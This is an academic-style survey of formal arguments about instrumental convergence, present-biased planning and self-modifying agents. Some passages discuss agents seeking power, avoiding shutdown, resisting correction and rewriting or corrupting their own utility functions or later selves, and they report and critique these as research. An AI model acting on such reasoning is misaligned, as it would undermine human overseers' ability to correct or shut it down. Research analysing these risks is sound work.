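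An agent with randomly drawn desires is as likely to prefer a history in which it dies early as one in which it survives, so it tends to favour an option that offers more possible histories, even if many of them are short. The example may seem perverse because nearly everyone has a strong desire not to die.

### Does the test count the right things?

Critics who read Gallow's argument online objected that Proposition 3 compares pairs of plans, when it should count the first steps agents will take, since the thesis is about those steps. Suppose an agent has a million steps in which to change the world. One plan makes a million small changes. Another spends the first step improving the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Random desires may be equally likely to favour either plan, yet nearly every agent's best plan may start with improving its technology.

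Gallow replied that two biases have opposite effects here. If the first step opens up more choices, more plans begin with it, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger. A critic answered that neither bias would arise in a predictable world where the agent always had the same number of actions, but that technology would still be worth having there.

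The subgoal an agent favours can depend on whether it values only outcomes or whole histories. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to fetch a ladder or sit down, then chooses between two further actions. If it sits down, both actions lead to prize a, but if it fetches the ladder, one leads to b and the other to c. If the agent cares only about the prizes, and they are equally likely to be its favourite, it fetches the ladder with probability 2/3. If it instead places an independent value on each of the four possible histories, the probability is 1/2, because two histories begin with each first step.

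The critic's argument works for desires about results, but not if every difference in how the agent reached them matters just as much. Gallow is right that an agent might care about its own actions, but his third assumption also makes two histories that end with the same prize no more alike in value than any other two. Other critics rejected this assumption for a similar reason. Someone who likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. If we allow for such resemblances, subgoals that give an agent more control over results should do better than they do in Gallow's test, though how much better depends on which resemblances matter to the agent.

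### Power in a network of states

The best-known formal argument for convergence uses a narrower kind of goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each possible next state. A reward function R gives every state a reward. A number γ between 0 and 1 determines how much the agent cares about later rewards, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1.

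They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For each reward function, they work out how much the agent could get from a state onward, and then take the average:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the value of s if the agent follows an optimal policy from s onward. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

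Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. A dead end where the agent must stay forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can instead settle either where it is or in a neighbouring state, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

As in "Take or Wait?", the difference depends on what the agent will do later. If its later policy did not depend on the reward function, the average in every state would be 1/2, however many options the state offered. Turner and colleagues use V*, and so assume that the later self chooses optimally for the same reward function.

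The theorems define "most" reward functions by considering every way of rearranging a function's rewards among the states. A result holds for most reward functions if, whichever function we start with, at least as many of these rearrangements support the result as oppose it.

In the main example, the agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or enter a state that it can never leave, which represents being shut down. Each room contains two connected places. The agent can settle in only one of the places on the left, but in either of those on the right. Everything it could do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of corresponding places produces a reward function that makes going right better. So each rearrangement of the rewards that favours the left is paired with one that favours the right, and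 some that favour the right remain unpaired.

The preference for more options depends on how much the agent values later rewards. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state. When every state's reward has the same distribution, the first state on the left and the first state on the right are equally likely to have the higher reward, so neither direction has an advantage.

At the other extreme, some agents care only about their average reward over an unlimited time. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions lead such agents to avoid ending up in any one state if they could settle in others. An agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so to avoid ending up there it must never enter. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but replacing its score with arbitrary rewards. A player who goes left meets a ghost and stays forever on the "game over"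 screen, while the other directions leave thousands of places to end up, so most rearrangements of the rewards favour staying alive.

This theorem describes where an agent ends up, but not necessarily how it gets there. A robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room may still cross it. If two routes lead to some of the same places, the one that gives more power can be a detour. Suppose a short corridor leads to prizes 1 and 2, while a slightly longer one leads to prizes 1, 2 and 3. The longer corridor gives a patient agent more power, about 3/4 compared with 2/3. But two agents in three will have prize 1 or 2 as their favourite, so they should take the short corridor.

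### Agents that don't choose optimally

Few real agents follow an optimal policy, and Turner and Prasad Tadepalli tried to drop that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any decision rule that depends on a parameter, such as a utility function. Roughly speaking, a rule is *retargetable* from A to B if changing the parameter can switch its choice from A to B. They show that, for most parameter settings, retargetable rules lead to the larger of two sets of outcomes.

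The rule need not involve planning. In one example, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the rule selects A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to B. A rule that always selects A is not retargetable, because changing the parameter never changes the choice. Turner and Tadepalli also show that a rule can be retargetable even if it chooses at random.

Turner and Tadepalli's result is consistent with the calculation for the five prizes, in which expecting a random later choice removed the bias towards waiting, because the two cases involve different kinds of randomness. A rule that picks one of the five prizes at random will pick one of the later four with probability 4/5. The agent in the earlier calculation makes its first choice carefully and expects only the later one to be random. Its choices don't follow the pattern that Turner and Tadepalli describe.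 If four prizes are worth 1 to the agent and the fifth is worth 0, it will take today's prize in four of the five possible arrangements. So their result covers many agents that choose badly, but not every agent that expects to choose badly later.

These theorems may not apply to real systems. Turner (2022) suggested that most agents' goals conflict with ours and that an intelligent agent would therefore very probably resist correction. But optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced" from the policies that real systems learn, according to a note added to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) after its acceptance.

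### From most goals to the goals an agent has

Thorstad raises a problem with counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that are all harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it. If the network is large enough, it contains a counterpart of everything the agent could do in either room, so most rearrangements of the rewards favour going to Dreamland.

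If we take that result at face value, designers can easily make an agent harmless by offering it Dreamland. If we instead think a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, we can't predict what it will do from the number of states. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second view, which seems the better one. The theorem is correct, but its count helps predict behaviour only if the states differ in ways the agent might care about. The same question came up about histories in the ladder example.

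Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were rearranged. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if these values were swapped, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes would create many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one.

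Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. One of Gallow's online critics made a similar objection to his use of random desires, arguing that only the goals that training produces matter. Gallow replied that he had picked the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to the thesis, and invited critics to propose a better one. That is a fair defence of using random desires to test Bostrom's argument, but it gives no reason to expect real agents to have such desires.

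Even an agent that seeks power might seek very little of it. Thorstad argues that to show artificial agents are likely to cause a catastrophe, we would need to show that they would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is also useful to an agent that wants to save the whales.

### How much can we predict without knowing the goal?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a version of the thesis that needs fewer assumptions. Earlier theorems often depend on a particular kind of environment. For example, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares model a world divided into regions, where the way an agent allocates resources among them generates new resources at the next step. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees with at least three possible outcomes.

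At any point in the tree, each strategy the agent could follow from there leads to a lottery over outcomes. The agent has more power when the set of these lotteries is larger. Tarsney assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of those utilities, that every utility function is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

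How strongly such an agent favours power depends on what we mean by a larger set.

| How the larger set relates to the smaller one | What the agent does when choosing between them |
|---|---|
| It contains the smaller set and more | Chooses the larger set more often than not |
| It contains the smaller set with room to spare in every direction | Almost certainly chooses the larger set |
| It contains a copy of the smaller set with some outcomes swapped, and more | Is at least as likely to choose the larger set |
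| It contains such a copy with room to spare in every direction | Chooses the larger set more often than not |

These results cover some familiar subgoals. If an agent that stays alive could always do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death, then survival never reduces the set. Free information never reduces it either, because the agent can ignore what it learns. This result is closely related to Good's theorem.

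Gallow objects that calling power useful is trivial if we define power as an ability to pursue one's ends that has no drawbacks. Tarsney agrees that his own results are elementary but thinks they still matter, because an agent that values a larger set of options may give something up to get it. When the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance of reaching the larger set.

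Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are five possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any outcome it likes, leaving a 1/4 chance of each of the others. In another, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/7, leaving 1/7 for each of the other four. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, expects a value of 1 from the first position and 6/7 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, expects 1/4 from the first and 3/7 from the second. We can't say which position a random agent will prefer until we know how common each kind of agent is.

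The problem is smaller for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would appeal to both kinds of agent unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt itself would set them back a lot. In a world with many competing agents, where none can hope for that much control, Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

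He also explicitly assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change and that it will go on maximising expected utility. Without this assumption, even his simplest result can fail. Suppose an agent can choose between a position that guarantees outcome a and one that allows a later choice between a and b. An agent that trusts its later self will prefer the second position if it likes b better, and will otherwise be indifferent. If it expects to choose at random, it is as likely to prefer the first position as the second. If it expects to pick whichever outcome it now likes less, the extra option can only do harm, so it will never prefer the second position and may be willing to give something up to have b removed.

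## Later selves that would abandon the plan

People who put things off often have reason to remove one of their later options. Today they want to do a job tomorrow, but they know that tomorrow they will want to leave it until the day after.

Economists explain this by *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Let b be the factor that multiplies them. An agent with b = 2 counts a cost of 1 as 2 if it comes today, but as 1 if it comes tomorrow or next month.

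### A task that costs more each day

Suppose an agent must do a task on one of three days. The task costs 1 today, 1.5 tomorrow and 2.25 the day after, and b is 2. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) discusses a general version of this task, adapted from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. The table shows how the costs feel to the agent on each of the first two days.

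| | Do it today | Do it tomorrow | Do it the day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the costs feel today | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| How the costs feel tomorrow | – | 3 | 2.25 |

A naive chooser prefers to do the task tomorrow and assumes that it will. When tomorrow comes, acting feels like 3 units of effort and waiting feels like 2.25, so it delays again, and the task ends up taking 2.25. A sophisticated chooser foresees the second delay and knows that waiting today would lead to 2.25 units of effort. Acting now feels like only 2, so it does the task today, which actually takes 1.

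The sophisticated chooser is just as biased as the naive one. If the task had to be finished by tomorrow, both would leave it until then, because 1.5 is less than 2. When the third day is also available, the sophisticated chooser acts today only because it expects tomorrow's self to delay again. If it thought tomorrow's self would act with probability q, the average burden of waiting would be 1.5q + 2.25(1 − q), and it would wait whenever q was above 1/3.

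A resolute chooser plans to do the task tomorrow and does so, paying 1.5. By today's preferences that is the best result of the three, but the sophisticated chooser pays less.

The agent might also have a *commitment device*, an action it can take now to remove or penalise options of its later self. In this example, it can pay a price p today to remove the option of leaving the task until the third day. The price feels like 2p, so binding tomorrow's self feels like 1.5 + 2p in total, compared with 2 for doing the task today. The sophisticated chooser will therefore pay up to 0.25 for this. The naive chooser will pay nothing, because it thinks tomorrow's self will do the task anyway.

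So the agent makes binding its later self a subgoal only because it predicts that this self may abandon the plan, and the value of doing so depends on how likely it thinks that is. If q is above 1/3, the agent would wait even without the device, and the device is worth 0.375(1 − q) to it, which falls to zero as q approaches 1.

Without the commitment device, a sophisticated agent does the task today, which takes 1 unit of effort. If using the device took no effort, the agent would bind tomorrow's self to do the task, which would then take 1.5 units. It would be willing to delay because tomorrow's self couldn't put the task off again. Today's self prefers this, but someone who added up the effort without present bias would prefer that the agent had no such device.

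### Planning as a path through a graph

Kleinberg and colleagues represent a task as a set of points joined by one-way steps, each with a cost. The agent must get from a starting point s to a goal t and can never return to a point it has left. At each point, the cost of each possible next step feels b times as large as it is.

Let c(u, v) be the cost of the step from u to v. At u, a naive agent chooses the next point v to minimise

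b × c(u, v) + cost of the cheapest path from v to t

while a sophisticated agent minimises

b × c(u, v) + cost of the path it will actually take from v to t

The two rules differ only in the self-prediction in the last term. The sophisticated agent finds that term by working back from t.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than b times that of the lowest-cost path, however large the graph. Their proof also works back from the goal, t. Suppose the bound holds at every point nearer to t than u. From u, the agent could take the first step of the lowest-cost path, and its remaining cost would then be at most b times the minimum. The perceived cost of this option is therefore at most b times the cost of the whole lowest-cost path. The agent will choose an option that feels no worse, and its actual cost can't exceed its perceived cost because present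 costs feel larger than they are.

A naive agent has no such limit, and its cost can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. If the cost of our task rose by half each day for eleven days, the naive agent would delay ten times and incur a cost of about 57.7. The sophisticated agent does the task at once if an even number of days remain after today, and otherwise waits one day, so its cost is never more than 1.5.

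The kind of task matters too. *Present-Biased Optimization* (Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach, 2021) considers agents that must assemble a solution from separate items, such as a student choosing books that together cover a list of topics. Putting off a book doesn't make it longer. Fomin and his coauthors show that a naive agent that finishes in k steps spends at most k times the minimum effort. They also recount Kleinberg and Oren's earlier proof that a graph can make a naive agent spend far more effort than necessary only if the graph contains a large version of our task, with a long chain of delays and a way to finish at each point.

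An agent may also know that it is biased but misjudge by how much. Suppose it believes its extra weight is b′ when the true value is 2. In the three-day task, it expects tomorrow's self to act if 1.5b′ is less than 2.25. If b′ is above 1.5, it expects tomorrow's self to delay, so it does the task today. Kleinberg and colleagues find that agents that underestimate their bias can do exponentially badly, whereas those that overestimate it incur at most b′ times the lowest cost. The researchers cite evidence that most people underestimate their own bias.

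These are worst cases, and foresight can also make an agent pay more. Suppose b is 2, so immediate costs feel doubled. An agent can settle a debt by paying 201.8 tomorrow, or by paying 100 today and then either 1 tomorrow or 1.9 the day after. A naive agent expects to pay the 1, so paying today feels like 201 in total and it pays the 100. Tomorrow it puts off the rest, and it ends up paying 101.9 altogether. A sophisticated agent knows it would put off the rest and pay the 1.9. Paying today therefore feels like 201.9, so it waits and pays 201.8, which is 99.9 more than the naive agent pays.

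### Prizes, and options worth deleting

Foresight can do much more harm when the agent is collecting rewards. Suppose an agent with b = 2 can take one prize, which is worth 1 today and grows by half each day, up to about 57.7 on the eleventh day. On the tenth day the prize is worth 38.4, but taking it immediately feels like 76.9. That is more than 57.7, so the tenth day's self will take it. The ninth day's self foresees this and expects only 38.4 from waiting. Its own prize feels like 51.3, so it won't wait either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the sophisticated agent takes 1 today.

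The naive agent expects to hold out for the last prize. It waits until the tenth day, gives in, and gets 38.4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best possible reward, but a sophisticated one may get an exponentially small fraction of it.

This makes commitment devices very valuable to a sophisticated agent. If it could delete the tenth day's prize, the ninth day's self would compare 51.3 with 57.7 and wait. All the earlier selves would wait too, so the agent would get 57.7 instead of 1. Few problems need only one deletion, but Kleinberg and colleagues show more generally that in a graph with n points, where n is greater than b, deleting at most a fraction 2/k of the steps can always guarantee the agent at least 1/n^k of the best reward, for any k above 2. That share may be small, but it doesn't shrink exponentially as the graph grows.

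Sometimes an agent will do a job for a smaller prize but not for a larger one, because the smaller prize works as a commitment device. Suppose costs feel twice as large on the day the agent bears them. A job requires preparation that costs 3 on day 1, and the agent can then finish on day 2 for 3 or on day 3 for 5. With a prize of 9, the day-3 self would give up, because a cost of 5 would feel like 10. The day-2 self knows this and finishes for 3. To the day-1 self, the whole job feels like 6 + 3 = 9, which is just worth it. With a prize of 10, the day-3 self would finish. The day-2 self would therefore leave the work to it, since finishing on day 2 feels like 6 and waiting feels like 5. The whole job then feels like 6 + 5 = 11 to the day-1 self, so the agent doesn't start.

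An agent can use one bias to control another. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) gives the example of a person who wants to take a yoga class that requires effort of 10 and brings a benefit of 19. A basic gym membership costs 1 now and another 2 at the class, while a deluxe one costs 4 now and nothing later. The person has b = 2 and hates waste, so quitting feels like losing half of what they have already spent.

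With the basic membership, going to the class would feel like 19 − 24 = −5 and quitting like −0.5, so the person would quit. With the deluxe membership, going would feel like −1 and quitting like −2, so they would go. A person who foresees this buys the deluxe membership, although it costs more in total. Someone with the same present bias but no aversion to waste wouldn't join, because they would expect to quit either way.

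### Which kinds of discounting cause the conflict

Present bias is one example of a *discount function*, the set of weights that an agent gives to rewards at different times. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out exactly which discount functions are time-consistent. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. Its discounting is time-consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a constant α_k such that

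d(k, t) = α_k × d(1, t) for all t from k onward

For an agent to stick to its plans, its later selves must give the remaining rewards the same relative weights as its earlier selves did, though they may care more or less about all of them. Otherwise, we could offer the agent two rewards at different times that its earlier and later selves would rank differently. For example, an agent with present bias might today give equal weight to a reward tomorrow and one the day after, but tomorrow it will give the earlier reward twice as much weight as the later one.

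| Discounting | Weight on a reward | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Falls by the same proportion with each step of delay | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 until a set date, then 0 | Yes |
| Constant horizon | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ × delay), where κ is a positive constant | No |

Strotz showed that if the weight an agent gives a future reward depends only on the delay, the agent is time-consistent only if it discounts geometrically, meaning at a constant rate. This result doesn't apply to an agent with a fixed lifetime, because its weights depend on the date.

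An agent with a constant horizon, which always looks the same number of steps ahead, can put off a reward forever. Suppose an agent can collect a reward only once, the reward is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, and the agent cares only about the current step and the next. A naive agent plans to wait one step and then collect. At the next step it makes the same plan, so it never collects the reward. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead but seldom have this problem, presumably because few games reward this kind of waiting. They also prove that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in geometric weights, cause only small losses.

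*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime to avoid time inconsistency, which it attributes to an agent that "incorrectly anticipates her own actions". That is true of the naive chooser, but a sophisticated chooser with the same weights predicts its actions correctly and still can't carry out the plan it likes best.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) examines how such preference changes could affect an artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as an AI system with abilities at least as broad as a person's. In the paper's example, an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, it values a payment of 16 on Tuesday at 8 and a payment of 30 on Wednesday at 10, so it prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, it values the 16 at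 16 and the 30 at only 15, so it takes the 16. On Monday, it would therefore pay up to 2 to prevent itself from taking the 16 on Tuesday.

Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI might keep its later self from abandoning the plan by reducing that self's intelligence and resources, or by corrupting its information. The later self might then follow its old instructions rather than risk a bad decision. An agent using this strategy would want to make the lamps by the two doors less informative. They point out that the strategy works only if the present self can foresee most of the situations in which its later self will need instructions. The agent might instead rewrite its utility function to keep its current weights from changing.

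They also claim that if an AGI's utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, it would "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This argument relies on counting possible functions, so it has the same weakness that Thorstad found in counting rearrangements of rewards. We also need to know how likely the process that produces the agent is to give it each function. Lattimore and Hutter say that the most commonly used kind of discounting is geometric, which is time-consistent.

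### How expecting to fail can sustain failure

Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent that knows its weights on future rewards will change as a series of players, one for each step. In an *equilibrium policy*, no player would gain by being the only one to deviate, whatever has happened so far. They prove that at least one such policy exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, its rewards are bounded, and the distant future contributes less and less to its total. They do this by cutting off all rewards after some step, finding an equilibrium by backward induction, and then moving the cut-off later and later.

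There may be more than one such policy. In the example with rewards of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, one equilibrium policy collects at odd-numbered steps and waits at even ones, and another does the reverse. Under the first policy, the first self correctly predicts that the next one will wait, so it should collect 1/2 now, because any reward after the next step is beyond its horizon. Under the second, it should wait because it correctly predicts that the next self will collect.

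Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose between these policies because it moves first, and that it should wait and let the second self collect 2/3. But the first self controls only its own move. If the second self expects the third to collect, it will wait too, and the first self will get nothing it cares about. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that how the selves might settle on an equilibrium is poorly understood, and they take this as another reason to prefer time-consistent discounting.

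The choice of prediction can matter much more than this. Suppose an agent with b = 2 can exercise each day at a cost of 1, for a benefit of 1.5 the next day. After each day there is a 90% chance of another, so the agent can always expect nine more on average.

If the agent expects to skip every later day whatever it does now, exercising today is worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 to today's self, so it skips. Its later selves reason the same way, so the prediction comes true. If it instead expects to keep exercising as long as it hasn't missed a day, and to give up for good once it has, exercising today also preserves nine expected days of exercise, each worth 0.5 to today's self. The total is then −0.5 + 4.5 = 4, so the agent exercises, and this prediction also comes true.

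The effort, the benefits and the bias are the same in both cases. The agent that expects to fail does fail, because it believes that exercising today wouldn't lead its later selves to exercise. The agent that exercises is still following its present preferences, so a sophisticated agent can keep a resolution if it believes that one lapse would lead to others. This wouldn't work if the agent knew which day would be the last. That day's self would skip whatever happened before, so the previous day's self would have no reason to exercise either, and so on back to today, as with the eleven prizes.

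### "Pay for Ignorance"

An agent can distrust its later self even if what it wants never changes. In Gallow's "Pay for Ignorance", an agent wants only paperclips and values each one equally. It first chooses whether to give up 90 paperclips, and later whether to give up 1. Before either choice, a predictor that is never wrong examined the agent's program and awarded the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would give up the 1. The agent learns what the prediction was before the second choice unless it gives up the 90.

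Gallow supposes that the agent chooses whichever action it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it doesn't know the prediction, it gives up the 1 paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it has the 100. Once it knows the prediction, it would learn nothing new by giving up the 1 and would have one paperclip fewer, so it refuses.

| Plan | Paperclips at the end |
|---|---|
| Keep the 90, then give up the 1 | 99 |
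| Give up the 90, then give up the 1 | 9 |
| Keep the 90, then keep the 1 | 0 |

A sophisticated chooser sees that its later self won't carry out the first plan, so it pays 90 to stay ignorant of the prediction and ends with 9. A resolute chooser doesn't pay the 90, learns the prediction, gives up the 1 anyway and ends with 99. The condition about predictions fails here because the award depends on what the agent would do later.

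Gallow notes that if the agent could bind its later self to give up the 1, it would behave just like a resolute chooser. This ability would be worth up to 90 paperclips to the sophisticated chooser. Gallow adds that his argument does not depend on his choice of decision theory, but it would need a different example for an agent that judged actions only by their effects. Such an agent would never give up the 1, so it would have no reason to buy ignorance.

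### For and against keeping to the plan

"Pay for Ignorance" supports resolute choice more clearly than the Sirens example does because the agent's preferences stay the same, as they do in the harvest example. A defender of sophisticated choice can reply that the 99 were never available to an agent that chooses well at the second stage, because by then the award is settled and giving up a paperclip achieves nothing the agent wants. This seems right about the second choice on its own, but it also means the agent has good reason to want to be resolute and would give something up to become so.

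Cases of temptation are harder to judge. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* describes a person who wants to watch one episode of a television series during a break, but who will want a second once the first is over. A sophisticated chooser in this position would foresee this and watch nothing, despite preferring one episode to none before, during and after the break.

Under Gauthier's test for keeping a resolution, the person compares how they will do if they keep it with how they would have done without it. Without it they would have watched nothing, so keeping it leaves them better off even by the preferences they have when tempted. Thoma's objection about shifting standards also applies, because the tempted self would rank a procedure that allowed both episodes higher still. But all the selves agree that one episode is better than none, which counts against the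 sophisticated result of watching nothing.

The outcome of Gauthier's test depends on the case. In the three-day task, a resolute agent leaves the task until tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the test compares keeping the resolution with never having made it. Without the resolution, the agent would already have finished, at a cost of 1. Keeping it has a cost of 1.5, which now feels like 3. The test therefore releases the agent from its plan, and an agent that foresees this will do the task today.

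Thoma considers a different source of conflict in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018). Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences, known as the Allais paradox, violate the Independence axiom, so an expected utility maximiser who cares only about the money can't have both.

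Thoma imagines an agent called Frieda who has these preferences and faces the second choice in two stages. First there is an 89% chance that she gets nothing and the game ends. If it continues, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. She then prefers the certain million, although at the start she preferred to try for the $5 million. Her taste for money hasn't changed, and nobody else is predicting her choice. If she foresees this switch, she will pay to bind her later self to the plan, and so lose money for an outcome she could have had free by keeping to it.

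Critics take this loss to show that Frieda's preferences are irrational. Thoma answers with a dilemma about Frieda's ends. If she values gambles in their own right, at each stage she serves the ends she has by choosing her favourite of the gambles still available, and the critics can't show that she has made a mistake. If she values gambles only for the money they may bring, the loss is a mistake, but she can avoid it by carrying out her original plan. In either case, she doesn't have to become an expected utility maximiser.

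## Agents that can change their own goals or policies

An agent that distrusts its later self can remove some of that self's options. If it can also edit its own program, it can act more directly by changing what its later self will want or do. A *self-modification* is any action by which an agent changes its own later policy or utility function, whether or not it intends to. For example, a Mars rover modifies itself if it drives into a rock and damages its computer.

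*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises Omohundro's argument that an agent has reason to keep its present goals. It shows that the argument holds only for agents that predict how modifying themselves would change their later behaviour and judge the results by their present goals.

### Actions that choose the next policy

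In the usual model, an agent acts, observes something, and acts again. Everitt and colleagues add a second part to each action, which selects the policy that will choose the agent's next action. The agent can keep its current policy by selecting it again. In another version of the model, the agent selects its next utility function instead, and its later self follows the best policy for that function.

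The agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later utility by a constant factor γ, so its total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). It can modify itself in any way at any step. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but it makes the test harder, because an agent that doesn't modify itself when it can make any change also won't when it can make only some.

Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history, so a program that plays chess better after a thousand games may have followed a single policy throughout.

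No agent can choose among all possible policies. Each policy's actions include choosing the next policy, so for any list of policies to choose from, there are more possible policies than the list contains. The agent therefore chooses from a list of named policies, such as all computer programs. Everitt and colleagues prove that we can always add an optimal policy to the list.

Suppose an agent follows policy A, and its next action installs policy B. The *realistic* prediction is that B will choose the action after that, while the *ignorant* prediction is that A will. Making these predictions at every step gives two different sets of probabilities for whole histories, which Everitt and colleagues call the realistic and ignorant measures. They judge an agent's performance by the realistic measure and the agent's initial utility function, which they assume captures what its designers want.

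### Three agents playing chess

Let π and u be the agent's present policy and utility function, and π′ and u′ the ones that its action installs. Let h′ be the history after the next step, and V(h′, π) the agent's value from then on if π chooses. Three kinds of agent value an action differently:

- Hedonistic: average of [ u′(h′) + γ × V(h′, π) ], where V also uses the utility functions of later selves
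- Ignorant: average of [ u(h′) + γ × V(h′, π) ]
- Realistic: average of [ u(h′) + γ × V(h′, π′) ]

Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents all average over what they might observe next. The hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility functions its later selves will have. The ignorant agent judges it by its present utility function but expects its present policy to go on choosing. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its new policy will do, so it reasons by backward induction.

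Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on whether its move was legal and whether someone has just won, and its initial utility function equals this reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always gives 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10. Good play brings an average reward of 0.5 per step. After the agent changes its utility function, its later self will consider all moves equally good, and its careless play will bring only 0.1 per step. The agent can make one last good move in the same step as the change.

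| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function with a constant one that always gives the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues prove that always doing this is optimal for any hedonistic agent, because it achieves a value of 1/(1 − γ) and no policy can be worth more. The same result holds for a hedonistic agent that predicts its later actions realistically, so better self-prediction wouldn't help. The agent would know that it was going to play badly, but it would judge that play by the new function. Such an agent might come to care only about surviving, so that nobody could change its utility function back, or it might not care whether anyone shut it down. Everitt and colleagues leave open when each would happen.

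The ignorant agent gives the same value to any two policies that differ only in which policy they install next, so it may or may not type the command. An ignorant rover would drive over the rock to save a minute, because it expects to go on choosing as before even if the impact wrecks its computer.

The realistic agent foresees that its later self would play badly and leaves its utility function alone.

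### Why a realistic agent leaves itself alone

The main theorem assumes *modification-independence*. The agent's utility and its observations may depend on what it does in the world, but not on the modifications themselves. Let Q₁(h, a) be the realistic value of taking action a after history h, by the agent's initial utility function. If the initial policy π₁ is optimal by this standard, and π_t is the policy in force at step t, then whatever the agent has observed,

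Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Any later policy makes a choice exactly as good as the one the original policy would have made in the same situation.

1. The agent's first action is optimal by assumption, and this includes its choice of next policy.
2. Suppose that, after some observation, the next policy would choose worse than the original one. The agent could have made the same move in the world and kept its original policy. It would then have done better after that observation and at least as well after any other.
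3. The agent gives every observation some probability, so keeping the original policy would have had a strictly higher value. This contradicts step 1, so the next policy must choose optimally too. The same reasoning then applies to the policy after it, and so on.

Everitt and colleagues describe the realistic agent's optimal policies as "essentially non-modifying". The agent may still replace its program with a faster one that makes the same choices. It may also adopt a policy that would lead to bad actions in situations the agent will never reach.

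Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This gives little reassurance, because the ignorant agent also has such a policy and may still wreck its computer. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

Everitt and colleagues also show that every self-modifying policy has the same realistic value as some fixed policy for acting in the world. A fixed policy can already respond to everything the agent has seen, so whatever the agent could achieve by switching policies at step 50, it could also achieve with a policy chosen at step 1. An agent in this model therefore shouldn't sacrifice anything to gain the ability to rewrite itself.

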